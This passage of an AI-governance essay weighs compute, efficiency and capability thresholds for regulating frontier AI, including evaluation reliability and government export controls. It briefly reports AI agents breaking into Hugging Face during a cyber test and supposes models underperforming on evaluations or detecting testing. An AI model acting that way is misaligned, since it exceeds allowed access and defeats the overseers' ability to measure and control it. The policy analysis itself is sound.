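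The main argument on the other side concerns bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all necessary, so the slowest ones hold back the rest. A simple version has two tasks, with output Y given by

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

Suppose production requires two tasks, and output is 1 when people perform 2 units of each. If machines then perform the first task in unlimited amounts, output rises only to 2, because people still perform just 2 units of the second. Jones and Tonetti project growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues historical patterns. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, their model produces infinite income, but not until around 2060. They call their numbers preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated, a step they call heroic.

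Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation sooner than Jones does. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* takes a position between the two. It argues that automated research would probably still cause an explosion in technology, but that the explosion could come later than the standard models imply, because a million AI researchers can't speed up progress much unless they can divide the work into useful pieces.

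Most economists expect far slower growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that included 69 economists and 52 AI experts, economists' median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year. They gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario in which, by 2030, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was 3.5%, with an 80% interval from 1% to 7% for 2050. The next table applies the earlier arithmetic to these rates, assuming they hold for the whole world.

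| Yearly growth | Basis | Years to 1,000x |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | Economists' median with rapid AI progress | 201 |
| 7% | Top of their 80% interval | 102 |
| 13% | Jones's fastest scenario for 2040 | 57 |
| 30% | Explosive growth | 26 |

On its own, even explosive growth would weaken the line more slowly than better algorithms and chips. With all three included, raising world growth from 3% to 30% shortens the 1,000-fold change from about 4.5 years to 3.9. But an economy growing at 30% would also build chips and fund research much faster, so the change would probably take less than 3.9 years. Explosive growth would therefore weaken the line mainly by speeding up progress in algorithms and chips.

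A bright line might itself prevent such fast growth. The arguments for explosive growth depend on AI that can replace human workers in most jobs, which a strict line might forbid. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but think this would generally require lasting global coordination, which might be infeasible. An enforcer able to maintain a worldwide line would already have that coordination. If the line permitted such AI because people had found it safe, the enforcer would have to deal with rapid growth and respond faster as data centres multiplied.

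Growth is a poor warning of danger from AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that bottlenecks which slow the benefits of AI may speed up its risks. An economy has to automate nearly every task to get rich from AI, but an attacker needs to damage only one essential part, such as the financial system. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky holds an extreme version of this view. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes his expectation that growth will stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. If either is right, capping growth at a few per cent might not prevent the catastrophe the cap was meant to stop.

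### Buying chip factories and influence

A rich actor could try to escape controls on existing chips by financing its own factories. This is easier to counter than a breakout at an existing data centre, because an advanced chip factory takes years to build and depends on rare equipment. The industry is also concentrated. Business Standard reports that, according to the IMF, Taiwan and South Korea supply almost two-thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware. An enforcer could require a licence for each advanced factory without restricting the owner's other investments, though it would then have to control chip production as well.

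Influence over the enforcer is harder to deal with. A company could offer inspectors money or well-paid jobs, and a government could pay so much of the enforcer's budget that inspectors would not dare to inspect its data centres. A bright line gives some protection against bribery, because a corrupt inspector has to report a false number that other inspectors can check. The enforcer could also rotate its inspectors, recruit them from rival countries and forbid them to work for the companies they inspect.

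None of this would stop a wealthy group from lawfully persuading people to raise the line. Companies already help write the rules that will apply to them, as Anthropic did with its draft bill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid scenario, the median forecast is that the richest 10% of Americans will hold 75% of the country's wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050, which would give a small group a lot of money to spend on politics.

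The risk that rich actors will use their influence to move the line is a reason to limit how unequal wealth becomes, or what it can buy in politics. If everyone's wealth grew tenfold, nobody's share would change, and a rich group could gain influence even if the economy weren't growing. A national government can tax large fortunes and restrict political donations without slowing growth much. But a treaty coalition has no such power over its largest members, and a country that produces a quarter of the world's output can threaten to leave if the others won't move the line.

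## Can the line be moved or redefined fast enough?

The dispute over the 10^25 FLOP threshold showed that an enforcer has to lower the line as algorithms improve, but raise it as training budgets grow so that it doesn't cover more and more ordinary models.

### How many models cross a fixed line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They assumed that the world's AI compute would grow about 4.1x a year, with 30% to 40% of it going to train models for release. They divided that training compute among models of different sizes as in earlier years, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used roughly 90% of training compute.

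| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP | Total above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

These figures are medians, and the 90% intervals for 2028 run from 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and from 45 to 148 above 10^26. Kumar and Manning's intervals for 2020 to 2023 contained every observed count, but this is a weak test because they had fitted the model to data from the same years. Later evidence mildly supports the forecast. In April 2025 Epoch AI counted about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26, in line with the forecast for that year. The median forecast for the end of 2026 also included two models above 10^27, and the leading models have reached about that size.

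The last column exaggerates the contrast because it counts only each year's new models, while the other columns count every model released so far. In 2028 the total above 10^25 rises by about 48, roughly three times the 15 new models near the frontier.

A regulator who reads safety reports can use these numbers to estimate workload. Under a worldwide ban at 10^25, the forecast roughly indicates what would be lost. By 2028 the ban would have prevented about 165 models that somebody wanted enough to pay for, most of them presumably harmless, and pressure to raise the line would grow every year.

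### Lowering the line on a schedule

An enforcer worried about better algorithms could announce in advance that the line will fall by a factor of s each year. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a safety margin that starts at M becomes, after t years,

M × (s/g)^t

With M at 100 and s at 3, the margin stays at 100 if efficiency improves 3x a year. If efficiency improves 6x a year, the margin halves every year and lasts 6.6 years, compared with 2.6 years under a fixed line. If efficiency improves only 1.5x a year, the margin doubles every year, and the enforcer forbids more harmless work each year for no benefit.

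A schedule for lowering the line is still a rule, so developers can plan around it and officials don't have to make judgments. But a falling line soon reaches ordinary work. After five years, a line that started at 10^25 FLOP would be at about 4 × 10^22. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, a run of that size takes about 29,000 chip-hours and costs less than $60,000. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered could finish it in about 75 days. The enforcer would keep its margin, but the line would no longer exempt nearly everyone, and a forbidden run could be done without a conspicuous building.

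Lowering the line also does not affect models that developers trained legally while it was higher. After three years, a model trained at the original limit has used 27 times the compute the new limit allows. Its owner can keep improving it with post-training methods invented after it was trained.

### Counting efficiency as well as compute

An enforcer could try to measure the rate of progress instead of guessing it. Effective compute is a run's actual compute multiplied by e, the efficiency of the developer's methods relative to those of a reference year. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP in 2023 terms and a developer's methods are eight times as efficient as the usual methods of 2023. A run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP then counts as 1.6 × 10^25 and exceeds the limit, although its raw total is a fifth of the limit. Measuring each developer separately would also catch one with an unusually good secret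 method, which a schedule based on the industry's average would miss.

The yearly efficiency gain, e, is hard to estimate. An inspector could train small models with the old and new methods and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same error. But the result depends on the error level chosen, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they compared Transformers with LSTMs. Estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.5x to 60x. Because the gains compound, after three years an inspector using the lowest rate would allow runs of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, while one using the highest would allow only about 5 × 10^19.

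Using effective compute also loses much of the advantage of knowing early whether a run will cross the line. A developer can calculate a run's raw compute before starting it, but often can't tell how much a new method helps until trying it at scale. And since each discovery a developer makes tightens its own limit, developers would have a good reason to hide their best ideas from the inspector.

One possible metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 8 corresponds to guessing among eight equally likely tokens. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models (models before post-training) over time and suggested it as a metric for pacing AI development. An inspector who also knew each model's training compute could estimate how much of the improvement came from better methods. But that estimate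 would leave out gains from post-training and inference, and developers would all have to test their models on the same text.

Even the amount of raw compute used is open to dispute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that technical ambiguities in how developers count compute create loopholes. It proposes seven principles meant to reduce gaming, keep the count consistent between companies and countries, and avoid discouraging developers from reducing risks. The last aim matters near a hard limit, because a developer with 2% of its compute allowance left may leave out some safety training if that training counts toward the total.

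The enforcer must also decide what counts as one model. Fenwick & West's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a "mixture of agents", a system that combined six openly available language models so that each could use the others' answers. It beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on an automated test of chat responses, although each of the six was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. An enforcer could add up the compute of all six, but then a harmless program that consults many models might exceed the limit. If it counted only the largest, developers could assemble a system better than any permitted model without training anything.

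### Tying the line to the frontier

A frontier-relative threshold is set as a fraction of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could note the largest existing model every three months. Any model trained during the next three months that was at least a tenth as large would face extra reporting duties.

The number of models covered stays nearly constant for a simple reason. If models near the frontier take 90% of the year's training compute, the largest run takes a share s, and the average model in the group is a fraction f of the largest, the number of models is

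n = 0.9 / (s × f)

If s is 16%, the middle of the range Kumar and Manning assumed, and f is 39%, the average when sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, then n is about 14. Growth in compute doesn't appear in the formula because it enlarges all the runs together. The forecast is therefore stable because it assumes that the shares stay the same. If one company pulled far ahead, the line would rise with it and cover fewer of its competitors.

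This is a good design for overseeing the leading developers. The regulator's workload is predictable, small companies stay exempt, and legislators don't have to pass a new law every time training budgets grow.

A line set as a fraction of the largest training run can't keep a fixed capability out of reach. Suppose the largest run so far used 10^27 FLOP, the line is a tenth of that, and a dangerous capability needs 10^28 FLOP, or 100 times the line. If the largest runs grow 4x a year, the line reaches 1.6 × 10^27 after two years. If efficiency also improves 3x a year, the capability then needs only 1.1 × 10^27, and a permitted run can produce it. If the line had stayed at 10^26, the capability would still need 11 times the permitted compute.

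If the enforcer banned all runs, including its own, above a tenth the size of the largest, the largest run would stop growing and the line would become a fixed threshold. If the enforcer exempted itself, its own growing runs would raise the line for everybody else. That might suit a superintelligent enforcer that only wants to stay ten times ahead of any rival, but it would be a bad way to prevent engineered pathogens. Kumar and Manning likewise say that the choice depends on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute compute or its compute relative to the frontier.

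### Combining several tests

The American reporting laws already combine compute with revenue, and a legislature could add tests of what a model can do. How it combines the tests matters more than how many it uses. Suppose a compute test and a capability test each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If the rule applies only to models that both tests flag, it misses 36% of dangerous models and wrongly covers 1% of harmless ones. If it applies to models that either test flags, it misses 4% and wrongly covers 19%.

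A reporting law can reasonably require both, since it is meant to avoid unnecessary burdens. A ban meant to stop every rival would have to apply when a model fails either test, and it could not include the revenue exemption. The 4% figure is also optimistic because it assumes the errors are independent. Someone who hides a training run from the people counting its compute will also hide the model from the people testing it.

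### How quickly lawmakers can act

In the EU, the Commission has the legal power to make these changes. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, which Fenwick & West quotes, it must amend the thresholds when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", taking into account developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

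The wording doesn't settle whether the Commission should lower the thresholds or raise them.

California's SB 53 gives officials less power. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The department can't change the 10^26 figure itself, so the legislature would have to pass a bill.

New legislation is slower still. European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and its duties for models with systemic risk began in August 2025. Over those 20 months, algorithmic efficiency would have risen about sixfold at 3x a year and a hundredfold at 16x. In the United States, a new federal law would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks are probably attainable. But President Trump opposes any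 binding AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. After the November 2026 elections, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Wiblin expects an override to be hard unless Congress weakens the rules.

A simple calculation shows how fast the updating has to be. If an enforcer revises the line every u years, and each revision takes another d years to go from measurement to effect, every new line has to last for u + d years after the measurement behind it. The margin at the time of measurement must therefore satisfy

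M > g^(u + d)

If the line is revised once a year and each revision takes a year, the margin M must exceed 9 when efficiency improves 3x a year, 36 at 6x and 256 at 16x. A technical body that revised the line every month, with a month's delay, would need a margin of only 1.2 at 3x a year and 1.6 at 16x. These figures assume steady progress. A sudden tenfold gain, like the one from the first reasoning models, would require a margin ten times larger.

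If the slower estimates are right, ordinary lawmaking can therefore keep up, provided that legislators leave a wide margin and revise the line every year. To keep up with the faster rates, they would have to let a formula or officials change the line, and letting officials do it gives them discretion that bright lines are supposed to avoid. Even a monthly revision needs some estimate of how much compute the dangerous capability now takes, and that measurement is still missing. Each reduction also makes somebody's lawful project unlawful, so it will meet organised opposition, whereas few people with money at stake would object to raising the line.

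### Limiting what companies use their compute for

A different approach is to slow the research that makes the line go out of date. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's compute that it spends on making AI more capable. They work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Their limit would cover training more capable models, experiments to improve algorithms and data, and running AI systems that help with either. In their example, a company's compute changes as follows:

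| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The proposal fits the bright-line reply well in that it restricts one use of compute but still lets the company buy as many chips as it likes and earn as much as it can from its existing models. Unlike a threshold on the size of a training run, it also covers the small experiments in which researchers discover more efficient algorithms.

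Measuring how much computing goes to capabilities research would need much more detailed supervision than a threshold. Each company would keep a database of every job run on its chips, recording who started it, when it ran, which chips and model it used, and what data went in. Jobs started by AI agents would be linked to those agents. Staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as other work. An outside auditor would check the disclosure.

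The random sample is useful because companies would draw it in proportion to compute. If 5% of the compute in the exempt category really went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 projects would include at least one capabilities project 79% of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise it from the company's records, which might describe it as safety work.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic audit isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even during a slowdown. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company reporting 20% might be using 26%. They worry most that a company could have the forbidden work done on somebody else's chips or misclassify capabilities research as something else. Neither requires anyone to lie outright, since a manager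 can choose the convenient reading of an unclear definition. The company's leaders might also lie, or fail to notice employees who do.

The first loophole affects other schemes too. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that people can get round nearly any limit on AI research by working on chips that nobody effectively monitors. He concludes that almost every plan short of switching the chips off needs verified disclosures of how compute is allocated. The unmonitored share could be large, because a rule for the leading laboratories would not cover most of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, only about 11% of the 15.7 million that existed in late 2025.

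Misclassification is harder to fix because no definition can perfectly separate work that improves capabilities from work that doesn't, as Westover and Sheffield (2026) say in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather count a harmless project as capabilities research than miss a dangerous one. They also say that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, and that exempting less would make the rule easier to apply. So although the limit on the share is a number, the definition of what counts toward it is closer to a standard than to a rule.

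The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, tried to avoid some of these judgements. It suggests that companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. A company could still do capabilities research under the safety heading, but it would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. To close another gap, companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' conversations. However, a company might avoid running safety experiments on its best systems if publishing them would reveal how those systems work.

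A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities also weakens as the company grows. Cutting that share from 66% to 20% reduces capabilities compute by a factor of 3.3. But if the company's total compute grows 3.4x a year, the lower of the two growth rates Kumar and Manning considered, the permitted capabilities compute returns to its original level in about a year. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* instead recommends a hard cap on total compute for internal research, which would not rise as the company grows and could still leave compute for serving customers unrestricted.

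Even a large cut in compute may slow progress less than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one, so American companies could give up a big share of their compute and lose less ground to China than expected. Under the *Rosetta Stone* formula described earlier, training with 3.3 times less compute lowers a model's capability score by 0.168 × ln 3.3, or about 0.2, which better algorithms would make up in about eight months at the historical rate. This estimate leaves out the limit's other intended effect, which is to slow the discovery of better algorithms. In a version on their group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year. They think this most likely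 wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable.

The chips that companies move to customer service also remain available for research. A company at the 20% limit could increase its capabilities compute more than fourfold if it abandoned the rule and moved its other working chips back. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to a related plan by the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China would pause software progress while building up massive amounts of compute. If the agreement then broke down, the stored compute would make the burst of progress much faster. *How to pace the US frontier* accepts that international agreements carry this danger and says the danger led the group to propose "mutually assured compute destruction".

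## Can the line be drawn on dangerous capability itself?

A compute threshold has to keep moving because compute is only a proxy for dangerous ability. The enforcer could instead forbid the ability directly, for example by banning any AI system that can break into well-protected computer networks without human help. Such a ban would apply equally to a model that took 10^27 FLOP to train and one that took 10^22, so better algorithms wouldn't weaken it. It would also cover a model that was below the compute threshold but became dangerous through post-training or heavy inference, and it would still allow a huge weather model.

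Catching violators would still get harder over time, because better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed for a forbidden training run until the run no longer required a conspicuous building.

### Testing a model before training ends

The main objection to a capability line is that people can only learn what a model can do after training it, when a dangerous model already exists and may be impossible to contain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives this reason for limiting compute instead in its draft treaty, which would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The institute says it would ideally limit capabilities themselves, and it calls its own compute figure a gamble.

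One reply is that training takes weeks or months, and developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Inspectors could test each checkpoint and stop the run before the model reached the forbidden capability.

Inspectors would have to stop a training run well before the model reached the forbidden capability. In the *Rosetta Stone* formula, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so we can express the remaining distance as a multiple of compute. If inspectors test the model each time its training compute doubles, compute can almost double again before the next test. Post-training might then add the equivalent of as much as another tenfold increase, as it did for the first reasoning models on some tests. Inspectors would therefore have to stop the run while the model was still short of the forbidden capability by a factor of about 20 in compute. More frequent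 tests would reduce only the factor of two.

Inspectors could narrow the gap by giving each checkpoint some post-training before they test it, as a rival would. This takes time and compute, and it reveals only what today's methods can bring out. An unfinished model may also look weaker than it is, because developers usually shrink the parameter updates toward the end of training, which brings a late improvement.

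Testing can also be dangerous. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an OpenAI test of their cyber skills. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that developers shouldn't rely only on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated computing environment) to contain highly capable models. But to find out whether a model can break into protected systems, testers have to let it try something similar. An enforcer worried about being overthrown would run such tests on the systems it feared most.

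OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before it goes to the public. Either review can stop a release, but both happen after the model exists, when a ban on its existence would already have failed.

### Do smaller models give warning?

An enforcer wouldn't need to test the dangerous model if it could predict that model's abilities from smaller ones. Developers already use small training runs to forecast a large model's loss, its average error in predicting text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains that a loss figure means nothing by itself, so a forecaster has to link it to benchmark scores and then show that the benchmark reflects what the model can do in the real world. The forecasts also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, but both are improving rapidly. The institute thinks solid predictions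 might become possible if a halt stopped that progress. An enforcer might then be able to draw a reliable capability line, but only after restricting research, one of the broader controls that the bright-line proposal is meant to avoid.

The proposal that comes closest to a bright line on capability is to limit the loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, the measure of text prediction described earlier, and use it to inform shared safety standards. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity. A developer can measure it throughout a run and stop when it reaches an agreed value, which removes much of the timing problem. Better pre-training algorithms wouldn't weaken the limit, because a more efficient run reaches the same loss with less compute.

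The table gives OpenAI's published values, as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

| Log-perplexity | Abilities at that level |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
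| 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further abilities expected, but not known |

OpenAI measured these values on its internal code, which the models had not seen in training. A value of 0.91 corresponds to guessing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 to about 2.1. The models' abilities changed greatly across these seemingly small differences.

Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a stated milestone. One milestone would be a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The Vanguard USA points out that no other developer was reported to have agreed.

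His own account gives reason to doubt that small models provide much warning. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year. After it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another. According to the Free Press Journal, Pachocki stressed that it would have been hard to foresee which abilities would appear at which value. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. An enforcer can therefore infer from the loss that new abilities are likely, but not whether they will include designing pathogens.

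Perplexity leaves out post-training gains, which can be very large. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's graph showed little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. A perplexity limit that permitted GPT-4 with a small margin would also have permitted GPT-5.2.

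Comparing different developers' models is difficult too. Each company divides text into tokens in its own way, and longer tokens are harder to guess, so two equally good models can get different scores. Inspectors could correct for this by calculating the loss per character, but differences in training data are harder to correct for, since a model trained mostly on novels will predict code badly. thezvi nevertheless considers the measure highly useful, and quotes an employee of the testing organisation METR, writing personally, who prefers it to compute alone because so much progress comes from using compute more efficiently. This seems right, but a perplexity limit could fix only the part of erosion that comes from better pre-training, so other tests would need to cover the rest.

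### How far can anyone trust the tests?

To enforce a capability line, inspectors need tests difficult enough to show when a model has reached it. METR measures a model's "time horizon". A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a regulator banned models with time horizons of 40 hours or more, nobody could yet say with confidence which models were legal. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to prepare because skilled people usually have to work through them to find out how long they take.

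A model's score can depend as much on how testers set it up as on the model itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that humans can solve completely. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported two scores for Astra on the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for connecting models to the puzzles, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Under a ban on models that score above 80%, Astra would have been legal or illegal depending on the software.

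For a ban, the enforcer should go by the higher score, since a rival would use the best software it could find. But that makes a model's legal status depend on software that somebody may write next year. Specifying one set-up in the rule would give developers certainty, but it would also let them pass the test and improve the set-up afterwards.

Failure on a test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be about 3%, because the upper end of the 95% confidence interval after n failures is roughly 3/n. At that rate, a rival making 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rival's chance is no more than about 3%, testers would need about 10,000 failures in a row. They could run that many attempts at a computer puzzle that takes a minute, but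 not at a week-long attack on a realistic network.

A ban on high-scoring models would also give developers a reason to want low scores, whereas today they tune their models to get high ones. A developer could leave relevant material out of the training data and add it after the inspection, or train the model to refuse the test questions. A model might also underperform on the tests even if its developer did not intend it to. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are testing or training them, and current methods of auditing their behaviour to become less effective.

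The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, has agreements with five leading developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. It has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers supply versions with reduced safeguards so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. This arrangement depends on developers' cooperation, and a developer trying to evade a ban would supply a weaker version or no model at all.

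### What happened when companies reached their own lines

Leading companies already use capability thresholds to decide which precautions to take. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cybersecurity. A model at the High level removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find new security holes and use them to attack many well-defended systems without a person directing every stage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

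Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known types of weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage.

Neither company's thresholds are bright lines in the strict sense, because someone has to decide what counts as "many" systems or "significant" help, and much can depend on that decision. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true, because a model can help with known weapons without helping with novel ones. But an outsider can't check that conclusion as easily as a FLOP count.

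OpenAI's Critical level had its first real test in 2026. In early August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, would reach that level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that the model might. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, and its new monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it began releasing Astra in a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests. In November OpenAI said it was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

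Some of this is good evidence for capability thresholds. OpenAI announced that a model had crossed a threshold, which brought the company extra costs and scrutiny, and it restricted what the public could do with the model. It later withheld a product it could have sold. A company that treated its framework as publicity could easily have said that the model fell just short, since the tests leave plenty of room for that judgment.

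The same events would count as a failure under a ban. OpenAI took more than three weeks to get from "cannot rule out" to a definite answer, and Astra existed throughout that time. An enforcer would have to treat "cannot rule out" as crossing the threshold, which would forbid many models that turned out to be harmless. The Hugging Face intrusion, a serious incident, also happened before OpenAI had placed any model at the Critical level.

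OpenAI also wrote the threshold, tested the model and judged whether its own safeguards were good enough. The costly new monitoring suggests that some requirements became stricter when OpenAI rewrote the framework, so the rewrite didn't necessarily weaken it. But a company that can rewrite a rule while its own product approaches the limit can raise or lower that limit.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause when it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge had become hardest to keep when several companies were close together and near a dangerous capability, which was also when it mattered.

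This counts more against voluntary promises than against capability lines. A company that pauses alone falls behind, but a worldwide enforcer would hold every company to the same limit. Both companies have since asked for common rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published under Sam Altman's and Greg Brockman's names on 30 November, calls for shared safety standards and for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". A limit relative to people would at least stay fixed as training got cheaper, though enforcing it would still require a way to measure it.

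### A secret benchmark

The American government has tried a capability threshold of its own. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It orders officials to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

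The scheme is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day window and an early unsigned version would have made the scheme compulsory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define a covered model, and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

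Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy by September.

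Secrecy has some justification, because a published cyber test would tell developers what to hide and might give attackers ideas. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the scheme's real use is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private.

If the threshold is secret, however, developers can't adjust their behaviour in advance because they don't know whether their next model will be covered. The public also can't tell whether officials apply the same test to every company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models by it, without outside checks. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors while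 government agencies keep the final decision. These assessors could catch technical mistakes without making the tests public.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the government used a different power, export controls, to restrict two models that had already been released. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June (Willison 2026). The two have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable has more safeguards and is meant for general use. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model (Fortune 2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everybody. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the ban as the first known American use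 of export controls of this kind.

The government feared that hostile actors could get around the models' safeguards, or jailbreak them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying the government's standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying this, and the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge who was right.

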